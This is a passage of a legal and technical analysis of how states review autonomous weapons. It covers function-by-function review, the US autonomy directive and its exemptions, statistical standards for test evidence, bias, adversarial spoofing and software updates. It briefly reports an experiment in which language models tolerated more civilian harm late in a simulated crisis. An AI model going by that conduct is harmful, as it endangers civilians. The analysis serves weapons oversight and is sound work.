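The legal scholar Damian Copeland proposes reviewing an autonomous weapon function by function. Reviewers would identify the tasks governed by the law of armed conflict that the weapon will do instead of a person. For each task, they would ask whether the weapon can meet the legal standard in the conditions its users expect. If it can't, a person would have to do the task, or the state would have to restrict where and how forces use the weapon.

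The table shows how this might work for the loitering weapon. The findings are invented.

| Function | Legal duty affected | Possible finding |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising howitzers | Distinction and verifying the target | Good enough on open ground by day, but not among farm machinery |
| Detecting people nearby | Precautions | It misses people indoors, so keep it away from houses |
| Weighing civilian harm against military advantage | Proportionality | It can't do this, so a commander must |
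| Breaking off an attack | Cancelling unlawful attacks | Works only with a video link and an operator |
| Steering around trees | None directly | Leave this to the safety engineers |

This method shows exactly which duties a person must still carry out, whereas a general finding that the weapon is "lawful with human oversight" would leave the commander to work this out. It also allows a state to approve a weapon that can't assess proportionality, as long as a person does. Copeland thinks a state may want only people to judge doubt about a target's status, and under this method it could assign that task to a person.

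The method works less well if the software has no separate functions to examine. A single learned model might turn video directly into steering commands, without a separate step that identifies an object as a howitzer. Testers could still measure what the weapon hits, but they might not find out whether it failed to recognise a tractor or failed to notice the driver. Functions can also affect each other. For example, a weapon that detects people well when it flies slowly might miss them when it speeds up to chase a moving target. Reviewers therefore have to test the complete weapon as well as its parts. They also have to decide how well it must perform, since no treaty sets a numerical standard.

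### Approval, conditions and refusal

A review can end in approval, approval with conditions, or refusal. Autonomous incendiary weapons, which start fires or cause burns, are an example of approval with conditions. Buchan says a reviewer should forbid their use against people but could allow their use against structures and empty vehicles.

Buchan uses the example of an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun to show how a review can guide commanders. In tests, the vehicle distinguishes fighters from civilians accurately when it drives slowly over stable ground in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed, on rough ground or in bad weather. The reviewers could give commanders a checklist of these conditions. If technical experts can't show that an AI weapon is predictable and secure, he suggests stricter conditions, such as allowing it only for defence, only in stable surroundings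 or only under direct human control. If even these stricter conditions would not be enough, the state can't field the weapon.

The checklist has to be specific. Two officers could disagree about what "good weather" means, but they can easily check whether visibility is at least two kilometres. Some conditions don't need a checklist because engineers could build them into the vehicle, for example by limiting its speed whenever the gun is active.

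Buchan's advice for Where's Daddy? is less useful. Because the system tracks people to their homes, he wants the review to warn commanders about excessive civilian harm and require a careful assessment before each strike, but the law already requires that assessment. A more useful condition might forbid strikes on low-ranking fighters at home unless someone has counted the other residents.

### How many states review their weapons

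Fewer than 20 states are known to review new weapons, although Additional Protocol I requires reviews and has more than 170 parties. The United States and Israel conduct reviews without having joined the treaty, so at most 17 of its parties, or about one in ten, are known to comply. Buchan takes the figure of fewer than 20 from a 2019 article by Patrick Griffiths on an Australian policy website, and the number may have risen since.

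The count of states that review weapons may also have been too low from the start, because a state can review weapons without announcing it. But Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI wrote in 2015 that the vast majority of states had no review procedure, so secrecy probably doesn't explain why most states were missing from the count.

Probably more than one in ten of the world's weapons is reviewed, since the known reviewers include large arms producers such as the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel. But a producer's review doesn't help much when another state buys the weapon, because the buyer's army may fight in different terrain and the buyer may have joined treaties that the producer has not. Small states could reduce the cost of their own reviews by sharing technical experts and test data, as long as each made its own legal decision.

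### Does custom require a review?

A customary duty to review weapons would bind even states outside the treaty. Supporters of such a duty can cite the treaty's wide membership and the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which already provided for states to consider the legality of new weapons. But when nearly every state has joined a treaty, few are left to show what states do without a treaty obligation, a problem lawyers call the Baxter paradox.

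Buchan sees two problems with treating Article 36 as customary law. Most of its parties don't seem to follow it, and the two non-parties known to conduct reviews don't say that custom requires them to. The United States denies outright that it does. Israel calls reviews the best way to make sure a state uses only lawful weapons, but hasn't called them a customary duty.

The ICRC also derives a duty to review weapons from Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions. That article, which is customary law as well, obliges states to "respect and to ensure respect" for the law of armed conflict. The ICRC argues, and Buchan agrees, that a state can't do this without checking weapons before it fields them. This duty would be narrower than the one in Article 36, because it wouldn't apply during early study and would cover only the law of armed conflict.

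This argument is more persuasive than the claim that all of Article 36 is customary law. A government that gives its troops an autonomous weapon without finding out whether they can use it lawfully has hardly ensured respect for the law. But the argument doesn't establish what form the check must take, and a short memo from a lawyer might be enough. The United States and Israel already review weapons, so the dispute would matter mainly if either government decided to stop.

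### Secrecy and outside checks

States usually keep their reviews secret because the documents describe what a weapon can and can't do. Article 36 doesn't require states to publish or share the results, and no international body checks the reviews. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a review was thorough or a one-page formality.

Some governments have become more open about their review procedures. Australia has published its guide, and France has proposed that states exchange information and agree on best practices. A published procedure shows whether reviewers ask sensible questions, but not whether a particular weapon passed. States could also publish the decision and any conditions, though this would carry some risk, since an enemy who knew that a weapon could not be used in fog would know when to attack.

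The United States has become less open about its reviews of autonomous weapons. In March 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review in the US directive on autonomy. In 2023, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* reported that officials would no longer say whether any particular weapon was going through it. They gave no explicit reason.

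Congress has more access than the public. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in October 2026 on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes GAO's survey of one official involved in each project. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said their system's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

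These answers don't show that any of the ten systems is illegal. The principles come from a 2021 memo and aren't binding, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But reviewers need to know about problems that appear after approval, so the uncertainty over monitoring is worrying. The Pentagon division that helps teams apply the principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

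### The US directive on autonomous weapons

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, adds checks to the ordinary legal review. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, the government deliberately chose the flexible word "appropriate" because the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. The standard concerns broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and doesn't require a person to control it manually.

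This flexibility lets the same standard cover a ship's missile defences and a drone that searches for artillery. It also makes the standard hard for a weapon to fail, because a reviewer who thinks the weapon leaves too little to human judgement has no fixed minimum to cite.

Other parts of the directive are more specific. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status, and switch functions on and off. The weapon must also be robust enough to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures". Under the directive, this means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission, but the directive doesn't define those levels.

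Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The head of policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the head of research for the first and the head of acquisition for the second. A working group that includes lawyers and testing officials supports the officials making these decisions.

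Before development, the officials reviewing a weapon must confirm that its design allows for human judgement, limits engagements in time and area, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also need a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they need a completed legal review, test evidence, trained users, a system for monitoring changes, and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

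The directive exempts four groups of weapons from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the military intends them to act autonomously
- supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against urgent or massed attacks by engaging objects, not people
- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels in the same way
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as radio jamming, against objects

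Some systems fall outside the directive, including mines, unguided munitions, unarmed vehicles and cyber tools. They may still need an ordinary legal review. The next table applies these rules to a few examples.

| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Loitering weapon that searches for any howitzer | Yes | A type of target is not a specific group chosen by an operator |
| Missile fired at a tank chosen by an operator | No | It is semi-autonomous |
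| Supervised automatic gun that protects a crewed ship from missiles | No | It defends a crewed ship against objects |
| Automatic gun that shoots at people approaching a base | Yes | The exemption covers only objects |
| Automatic jammer that cuts a drone's radio link | No | It uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force on an object |
| Program that attacks enemy computers by itself | No | The directive excludes cyber tools |

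The first exemption depends on how the military intends to use the weapon. A drone such as the Altius, which can reportedly carry out an entire mission alone, could avoid the senior review if the Pentagon fielded it only for attacks on targets that an operator had selected. Commanders would then need the senior officials' approval to use it autonomously. But the software might let them do so without approval, so only an order would prevent it. Leaving the autonomous mode out of the fielded version would be safer.

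The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver clause covers that review and the section with its criteria, but doesn't mention the separate paragraph that requires legal reviews of all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Read literally, the clause therefore allows the deputy secretary to waive the senior review but not the legal review.

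Since December 2025, the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* (text in AGORA) has required the Pentagon to tell the defence committees in Congress about any waiver within 30 days. Each notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified, though the Pentagon can add a classified annex. The law also adds legal reviews to the annual reports on autonomous weapons that Congress had already required until the end of 2029. Under an earlier law, the Pentagon must report changes to the directive within 30 days.

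These laws let Congress question a waiver but not block it in advance. A weapon could be in combat for weeks before the committees heard about it.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires that AI systems be rigorously tested and that people can monitor and correct them. The memorandum doesn't specify which parts of the directive should change.

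The deadline passed on 3 September. No new text had appeared by early December, so the January 2023 version remains the latest public guide to the rules. The Pentagon may have drafted or issued changes without publishing them.

Former officials didn't expect radical change. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* quotes Michael Horowitz, who used to run the Pentagon office that receives requests for senior review. He saw more continuity than change and thought it sensible to update the policy as the technology develops. Jack Shanahan, who founded Project Maven, thought 90 days was enough for modest changes but not for a proper overhaul. He warned that speed without proper testing would be "a catastrophe waiting to happen".

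Senator Ruben Gallego was more worried, and warned in a letter to Hegseth that weaker safeguards could lead to civilian deaths and attacks on friendly forces (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He added that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident so that an ally would expel American forces from its bases. This risk gives the military a reason to keep reviews thorough, apart from any legal duty.

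The Pentagon has changed how the services submit legal reviews of counter-drone weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that a corrected memorandum requires them to send completed reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the legal adviser of the task force that coordinates counter-drone work. An earlier version gave this role to a deputy general counsel. The memorandum also requires officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone systems as a "risk of inaction". The new route could help the task force spot duplicated work, but the task force's job is to get these weapons into use, so the general counsel's office should make sure that it receives any objections unaltered.

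Congress may put parts of the directive into law. According to Arms Control Today, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill in June that would make the existing review process a legal requirement. The bill is also more specific about human judgement. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, and the weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would keep a register of failures and near misses. These rules would give reviewers firmer grounds for refusing a weapon than the directive's word "appropriate" does. But the bill relies heavily on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration has proposed cutting by two-thirds.

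The bill's future is uncertain. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on 17 November that Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final version, and had little time left before Democrats take control of both chambers.

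## Judging whether the test evidence is enough

Most people who review an autonomous weapon never watch it in action. They must decide whether a test report supports a conclusion such as "commanders can lawfully use this weapon against howitzers on open farmland by day". Testers can measure how often the weapon mistakes a civilian vehicle for a howitzer, but not whether its use is lawful, so they and the lawyer must first agree on a claim that trials could disprove.

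For the loitering weapon, the claim might be that it wrongly classes as targets fewer than 1% of the civilian vehicles it meets in daylight on open ground, with the software and settings that troops will use. No treaty sets this threshold, but reviewers can choose one by working out how many wrongful engagements it would allow on the roads where commanders expect to use the weapon.

### What to ask the testers

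The lawyer needs the number of trials, the conditions of each one, the software version and the testers' definition of a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking of any study that found no harm how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The lawyer can ask similar questions about weapons tests. If testers recorded only what the bombs hit, they would miss a flight in which the software marked three tractors as targets but the aircraft had no bombs left.

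The lawyer should also ask about trials that the testers left out. A weapon with a 1% failure rate has only a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. But if testers discard each failed batch and start again, the weapon has about an even chance of producing a batch of 300 with no failures within 14 attempts. Testers can avoid this problem by fixing the number of trials in advance and reporting all of them.

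Information about training data is harder to get, because companies often treat it as a trade secret. SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, published in August 2025, reports that some government representatives said they would never buy a system without access to this data. It is unclear how many states share this position. American reviewers can at least ask for a record of the AI models, versions and significant datasets that teams use to generate or test software, because the Pentagon's September 2026 software guidance requires teams to keep one, according to MeriTalk.

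### How many trials are enough

If the weapon passes 300 civilian vehicles and ignores them all, its true failure rate could still be above zero. By the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

The rule gives the failure rate at which a weapon would still have a 5% chance of a clean record. If the failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives p very close to 3/n when n is large. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the formula to surgeons for more than 30 cases. With fewer cases, it slightly overstates the limit. For the ten successful launches of Ukraine's TFL-1, it gives 30%, while the exact calculation gives 26%.

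The table shows how quickly the work grows, assuming 50 trials a day.

| Claim about the failure rate | Clean trials needed | Days of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 300 | 6 |
| Below 0.1% | 3,000 | 60 |
| Below 0.1% in each of twelve combinations of conditions | 36,000 | 720 |

The twelve combinations could come from three kinds of weather, two kinds of terrain and two types of target. Each needs its own 3,000 trials, because good results in sunshine don't make up for missing results in fog. Drug researchers do the same for patients of different ages, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If testers split 3,000 trials evenly, they would have 250 for each combination, which supports a limit no lower than 1.2%.

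Even 36,000 clean trials give 95% confidence only for each combination separately. To be 95% confident that all twelve rates are below 0.1%, testers would need about 66,000. Statisticians also use different conventions, so the lawyer should check which method the testers chose. For example, a University of York guide uses a stricter interval and requires 350 clean cases to support a 1% limit.

Test evidence can still be useful after a single failure. One failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%, and testers could still support the 1% claim with one failure in about 475 trials. Accepting a failure and running more trials is better than pressing testers for a perfect record, which would encourage them to explain failures away.

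These numbers are easier to reach for some tasks than for others. An unarmed drone carrying the weapon's camera and software can fly past ordinary traffic, so testers could collect thousands of encounters with civilian vehicles cheaply. Testing whether the weapon recognises a wounded soldier in smoke requires actors and careful staging, and testers may not be able to run 3,000 realistic trials.

The trials must also be independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help to predict the next. If testers fly past the same 20 tractors 150 times each, they have 3,000 passes but have learned about only 20 tractors. If the software misreads a tractor model they didn't include, more passes by the same 20 won't reveal the problem.

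### Matching the place of use

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate only for conditions like those in the trials. Those conditions include the mix of objects the software has to classify, as well as the weather and terrain. Suppose the software wrongly classifies 0.1% of cars and 5% of tractors pulling trailers as howitzers. If 95% of the vehicles in the trials are cars and the rest are tractors with trailers, the average failure rate is about 0.35%. At harvest time, when half the vehicles on a farm road might be tractors with trailers, the same software would have a failure rate of about 2.6%, more than seven times as high. If the test report gives a rate for each type of vehicle, the reviewers can recalculate the average for the mix they expect on a particular road.

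War also changes the people and places the tests represented. SIPRI calls this data drift and gives the example of disability, which affects around 16% of people in peacetime but up to 30% during a conflict. People may also move at different times and along different roads. Tests that matched a town before the war could therefore be a poor guide to it two years later.

Military experiments already have gaps of this kind. The Air Force's simulated battles, for instance, couldn't fully include the weather, so a reviewer could accept the planning software's high score in them and still refuse to rely on the software in a storm.

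### What simulation can add

A simulator might run 36,000 trials overnight, and official interest in simulated testing is growing. In December 2025, GAO recommended that the Pentagon's test policies require repeated testing throughout development, including with digital twins, which are computer models of a real weapon.

Running 36,000 simulated trials without a failure shows only that the failure rate is low in the simulation. If the simulator draws fog as an even grey layer, the weapon may do well there and badly in real fog, which drifts and has gaps. Testers can check for this by using the simulator to predict the results of real trials before they run them. If it predicts that the weapon will miss 2% of people in fog and the weapon actually misses 6%, they shouldn't count the simulated fog results.

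The rule of three applies to these checks too. If the simulator predicts the right outcome in all 300 comparison trials, it could still be wrong in up to 1% of cases. That isn't enough to support a claim that the weapon fails less than 0.1% of the time.

Simulation is more useful for choosing which conditions to test. If 100,000 simulated scenes show that mistakes cluster when the sun is low, testers can run more of their real trials at dawn and dusk. They can also use simulation to explore dangerous situations safely, such as a weapon losing its link above a crowd, before trying to reproduce parts of them on a range.

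### Biased data and good averages

SIPRI uses "bias" to mean a system's unintended tendency to treat certain groups of people unfairly and systematically. It says a biased system may mistake civilians for targets or fail to notice civilians near a target.

Software can mistake civilians for fighters when developers use indirect signs of enemy status because fighters don't wear uniforms. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) gives the example of software that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of an enemy, although migrant workers often use them. Software could also mistake armed hunters for a patrol, or a religious gathering for activity at a command post. In a hypothetical case from the SIPRI report, also by Bruun and Bo, a weapon recognises surrender only when people raise both arms above their heads, so it could attack someone who surrenders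 in another way.

A system may miss one group of people far more often than others if its training data contains few of them. Suppose testers check whether a system notices 3,000 civilians, 30 of whom use wheelchairs. If it misses 15 wheelchair users and nobody else, they could truthfully report a miss rate of 0.5%, even though the system missed half of the wheelchair users. Even if it noticed all 30, the miss rate for that group could still be as high as about 10% at 95% confidence, by the rule of three (3 divided by 30). Reviewers therefore need both the results and the number of trials for each group.

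SIPRI's work is more useful for deciding where to look for bias than for estimating how common it is. It draws on published research, five interviews and a February 2025 workshop where 15 experts discussed hypothetical weapons, so it doesn't measure the error rates of fielded systems. Drinkall's experiment with language models measured behaviour over time rather than bias against a group. The models tolerated more civilian harm late in a crisis than early on, a difference that a single average for the whole crisis would have hidden.

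SIPRI suggests that weapons reviews include tests for discriminatory results across groups, and that developers train systems on data from the places where forces will use them. However, collecting detailed data about a local population may require more surveillance of it. An army could reduce this problem for some tests by paying volunteers, but it would struggle to find volunteers from a hostile country.

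SIPRI argues that carelessly failing to take reasonable steps against bias could breach the duty to take precautions, even if nobody intended the harm. A government that found a bias in testing and ignored it would have a weak defence after a wrongful strike. Avoiding the tests wouldn't protect it either, because the argument also covers bias it should have foreseen.

### Enemies who look for mistakes

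The rule of three assumes that failures turn up by chance, but an enemy will search for them and repeat them. Suppose a paint pattern makes the software classify a bus as a military truck. Testers might never see that pattern in 36,000 ordinary trials, yet an enemy who discovered it could paint it on 50 buses in a week. Buchan adds that an attacker might hack into a system during its development, so the testers could be examining altered software.

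Reviewers need to know how hard the weapon is to fool. Testers can give a skilled team a budget and a deadline to try, then report how much time, money and inside knowledge the team needed. If four people succeed in two days with paint from a hardware shop, the weapon isn't ready for use near buses, even if it performs well on average. If they fail after three months, reviewers have some reassurance, but no percentage to use in a calculation.

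Senator Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth in June how the Pentagon would prevent manipulation intended specifically to cause friendly fire or civilian harm. He also asked whether its autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm during development and testing. The second question matters because a team that mainly tests whether an enemy can hide its tanks might never test whether an enemy can make a bus look like a tank.

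### Weapons that affect each other

Tests of a single weapon may not predict what ten will do together. Smoke from the first strike could block the next weapon's camera. If the weapons share sensor data, one that misidentifies a tractor as a target could send several of them towards it. Ten weapons form 45 pairs, and testing every pair could still miss problems that appear only when three or more are close together.

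Testers have to try out a group of weapons together. To support a claim that at most 1% of the group's missions go wrong, they would need 300 missions without a failure, each with ten weapons, or 3,000 individual flights. They can't get the same evidence by flying one weapon 3,000 times. Simulation may be the only affordable way to explore most of the combinations, but testers would still need a few dozen real group missions to check whether the simulator handles smoke and shared data realistically.

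### Does a reviewer need to know why a weapon works?

Buchan worries that an unexplained success may be luck. People who care mainly about results can reply that the law protects civilians from harm, and that a weapon that makes fewer mistakes causes less harm even if nobody understands its software. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before researchers worked out how it relieves pain. If reviewers insisted on software they could explain, they might have to choose a weapon that kills more civilians. SIPRI also reports that some technical experts think nobody can sufficiently audit systems based on machine learning, so a strict rule could exclude all such systems.

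An explanation of why the software passed its tests matters most when troops will use the weapon somewhere new. Suppose every howitzer in the training images stood on the same muddy range, and the software learned to recognise mud. It would get excellent results on that range, and a thousand more trials there wouldn't expose the problem. In a muddy field elsewhere, it might mistake a tractor for a howitzer and attack it. Someone who knew the software was relying on mud would have predicted this mistake.

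Testers can often find out what the software bases its classifications on without understanding every calculation inside it. They could put a howitzer on clean concrete and a tractor in mud, and see whether the classification depends on the vehicle or the mud. They could then hide the gun barrel, change the colour and move the camera in separate trials. Each trial tests one possible explanation, which is more reliable than accepting the software's own explanation.

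A measured failure rate is enough evidence when the trials closely match the conditions of use, the enemy has little chance to interfere, and the reviewers restrict the weapon to those conditions. Anyone who wants to use it more widely should provide either new trials or an explanation of the weapon's behavior that has held up under testing. Such an explanation is also valuable after a wrongful strike, when commanders have to decide whether to ground every weapon running the same software.

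### Turning weak evidence into conditions

If testers have covered only one of the twelve combinations, reviewers can approve the weapon for that one and prohibit the other eleven, rather than accept it for all twelve or wait for 36,000 trials. The table applies this approach to invented results for the loitering weapon.

| Evidence | What it supports | Possible condition |
|---|---|---|
| 300 clean trials on open ground, by day, in clear weather | A failure rate below about 1% there | Use only in those conditions, and plan for a rate of 1% rather than zero |
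| 30 clean trials in rain | A rate below about 10% in rain | No use in rain unless a person checks each target |
| No trials with people lying down or using wheelchairs | Nothing about noticing them | Don't rely on the weapon to detect civilians |
| A team fooled it with painted trailers in two days | An enemy could do the same | No use where the enemy can prepare civilian vehicles as decoys |
| Trials of one weapon at a time | Nothing about groups | Only one weapon in an area |

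Most of the experts SIPRI consulted wanted to keep autonomous weapons out of populated areas and limit them to objects that are military by nature. Both conditions reduce what the tests have to prove. A weapon that attacks only warships far from shipping lanes doesn't need thousands of trials with wheelchair users. Testers would still have to show that it can do the job that remains, which is recognising warships.

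Reviewers can also approve a weapon for a limited time while testers fill the gaps in the evidence. Hegseth's memorandum on counter-drone weapons encourages interim, conditional and time-limited approvals when tests support a finding of low or manageable risk, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The memorandum also tells officials to reuse relevant test data and earlier approvals for comparable decisions. This saves work when two bases have similar surroundings, but it would be risky to reuse data from a desert range for a base beside a city, where a damaged drone could fall on a street. A temporary approval should name the trials that testers must finish before officials renew it, or officials may keep renewing it without those trials.

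### Who checks the tests

In the United States, the independent Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is supposed to examine test evidence for major weapons. Congress created it in 1983, after scandals over poor testing. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, published by POGO, a group that campaigns against government waste, explains that the office approves test plans, confirms that the tests took place and evaluates the results. Reviewing lawyers without technical training need someone to do this for them.

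In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential work, and he estimated savings of $300 million a year. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that they had risen to 45 by January 2026. The number of weapons programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged some. Even with the shorter list, the office had almost four programmes for each civilian post in January, compared with about two before the cuts. This ratio is rough because it counts administrative posts and leaves out military staff.

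Staff told GAO they had to cover more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise. According to Breaking Defense, one gap was in electronic warfare, which includes the jamming that can cut a drone's link or hide its position. The office also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. Its cyber team recovered better, falling from ten posts to five and then growing to nine.

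DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) maintains the office continued to ensure adequate testing. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* notes GAO found a risk of undetected faults, not a confirmed case of one reaching troops. That is a fair caution, but an office with fewer experts is also less likely to find such a case.

Some weapons may avoid the office's scrutiny altogether. Its staff worried that the armed services could use a faster purchasing route to escape certain test requirements. In an August letter to Hegseth (U.S. Senate, 2026), members of both armed services committees wrote that only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on that route were on the oversight list in February. They also complained that the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July, which makes it harder for outsiders to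 check test results.

About a year after the cuts, the White House memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing and verifying national security AI. It also called for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. White House officials will review the methods before any publication, and parts may be classified. The Pentagon has to work through the director of the National Security Agency, so the methods may focus more on security than on whether a drone can recognise a tractor.

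The research group LawAI notes that Congress has also required a standard framework, in the defence act for 2026, for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses. A June 2026 bill in the U.S. Senate would require routine testing of military AI throughout its life against defined limits for safety, security and effectiveness. Such limits would help reviewers, who now have to decide for themselves what failure rate is acceptable.

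Standard methods should preferably be applied by people who don't benefit from a quick approval. Hegseth ordered a new structure for autonomous warfare on 30 September. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, one task force will handle the operational testing, training and deployment of autonomous systems. Its testers will know how troops use the weapons, which should make their trials more realistic, but they will also work for the organisation that wants to deploy the weapons. A reviewing lawyer therefore has good reason to ask DOT&E, or another independent team, to repeat some of the trials.

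## Deciding when a software update needs a new review

A test report describes one version of a weapon's software, which engineers may replace within days in wartime. At a symposium in May 2025, lawyers and technical experts discussed an enemy that puts tyres on its tanks so that an autonomous weapon's sensors no longer recognise them. Engineers can retrain the software with pictures of the disguised tanks, and the troops want the new version within hours. *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, a Lieber Institute article by two US Army officers, describes this scenario and discusses when such a change requires another legal review.

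Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, so the answer depends on whether the update has made an old weapon new.

### Following the tyres

Suppose the loitering weapon from the earlier examples has approval to attack tanks on open ground, but it ignores several tanks covered in tyres. Nobody has changed the weapon, so it isn't legally new. The commander now knows that one of the test results no longer holds, but missing these tanks wastes flights and doesn't endanger civilians. If the enemy had instead made buses look like tanks, the weapon still wouldn't be new, but the commander would have to keep it away from buses.

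When engineers retrain the software on a laptop, a light legal check is enough at that stage because no one is about to fire the weapon.

Loading the new version on Tuesday is the difficult step. The weapon has the same warhead and range, and it still looks for tanks. But retraining adjusts values throughout the software, which may now treat tyres as a sign of a tank. Suppose the old version wrongly classed 1% of all civilian vehicles as targets. The new version has the same error rate for most vehicles, but wrongly classes 20% of lorries carrying tyres as targets. If these lorries make up 2% of civilian traffic, the overall error rate rises only to about 1.4%. On a road beside a tyre depot, where they might make up half the traffic, the rate would be 10.5%. Nobody can tell whether the update matters legally until someone tests it on lorries carrying tyres.

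An officer might suggest lowering the weapon's confidence threshold for firing from 90% to 70% instead of waiting for the retrained version. This could put more civilian vehicles at risk than the retraining would, but a rule that covered only software updates would not require a review, because only a setting has changed.

On Wednesday, another unit asks for a version that also attacks the lorries supplying the tyres. The weapon clearly needs a new review, because this version adds to its targets a kind of vehicle that civilians also drive.

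### Tests for a material change

The table applies several official and expert tests to Tuesday's update. Buchan collects the first three.

| Test | What triggers another review | Does the tyre update? |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC | A modification that alters the weapon's function, or a later modification to a weapon that has passed review | Yes, under the second part |
| United Kingdom | Any change in use or capability | Yes, because the weapon recognises something it couldn't before |
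| Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert guide to the law on cyber operations | Significant changes | Unclear |
| US Army | A change that substantially alters the intended use or anticipated effects | Only if the effects on civilians differ enough |
| US directive on autonomous weapons (senior review) | Algorithms that "substantially differ" from the approved ones | Unclear |

The last answer is unclear because retrained software may run the same program with different learned values. An engineer could truthfully say the algorithm is unchanged, even though the weapon now attacks different objects.

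American rules aren't consistent either. According to the Lieber Institute article, a general Pentagon directive on the law of war requires legal review of all new or modified weapons, with no exception for small changes, but the Army's test adds the word "substantially". The article recommends a stricter definition, and specifically that the Army decide when retraining a lawful weapon on new enemy tactics requires another review.

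A new review should depend on whether the update could alter any finding or condition in the last one. This would be more useful than asking whether the change is "substantial" or "significant", which can lead people to measure how much of the weapon has changed. Lawyers need to know whether the consequences have changed, and a small software adjustment can have large consequences. For the loitering weapon, the findings and conditions would include the types of target, the error rate for each kind of civilian vehicle, the places where it may operate and the ways to stop it. If nobody knows whether an update affects one of these, reviewers should treat the update as material until tests show otherwise.

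Legal advisers can apply this test only if they know what the original reviewers approved. Participants in a 2023 expert meeting, whose report Buchan quotes, wanted weapon users and their lawyers to know the conditions behind each approval. They thought this would help people decide whether a weapon needed another review or its users only needed legal advice on a particular operation.

### Reviewing material changes or the whole life of the weapon

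Buchan argues that only a material change makes an existing weapon new, so states don't have to review AI weapons continuously. In one of his examples, software that defends a state's own computer networks needs another review if programmers modify it to pursue attackers into enemy networks. In the other, a drone made smaller and lighter to save fuel doesn't need one, because it still does the same things.

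Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders have argued for review throughout a weapon's life. In *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), Sanders and Copeland consider a one-off review too narrow for weapons with this kind of software. The Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024), by Copeland, a colonel in the Australian Defence Force, divides the work into three stages. Lawyers first tell designers what the law requires. Reviewers then decide whether the weapon is lawful before its first use in war. While it is in service, the state monitors whether it remains lawful. Copeland also reported that Australia would trial the function-by-function part of the review for 12 to 24 months.

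Buchan's reading of the treaty is better because Article 36 covers a weapon up to its adoption and doesn't mention use. His approach also lets reviewers concentrate on changes that could affect civilians, whereas a full review of every minor correction would overload them with paperwork.

Someone has to look at each update to find out whether it is material. Small changes can also add up. If ten updates in a row each raise the false identification rate by a tenth, an initial rate of 1% becomes almost 2.6%, yet each update might pass as minor compared with the one before. Reviewers can catch this by comparing every update with the last version that went through a full review.

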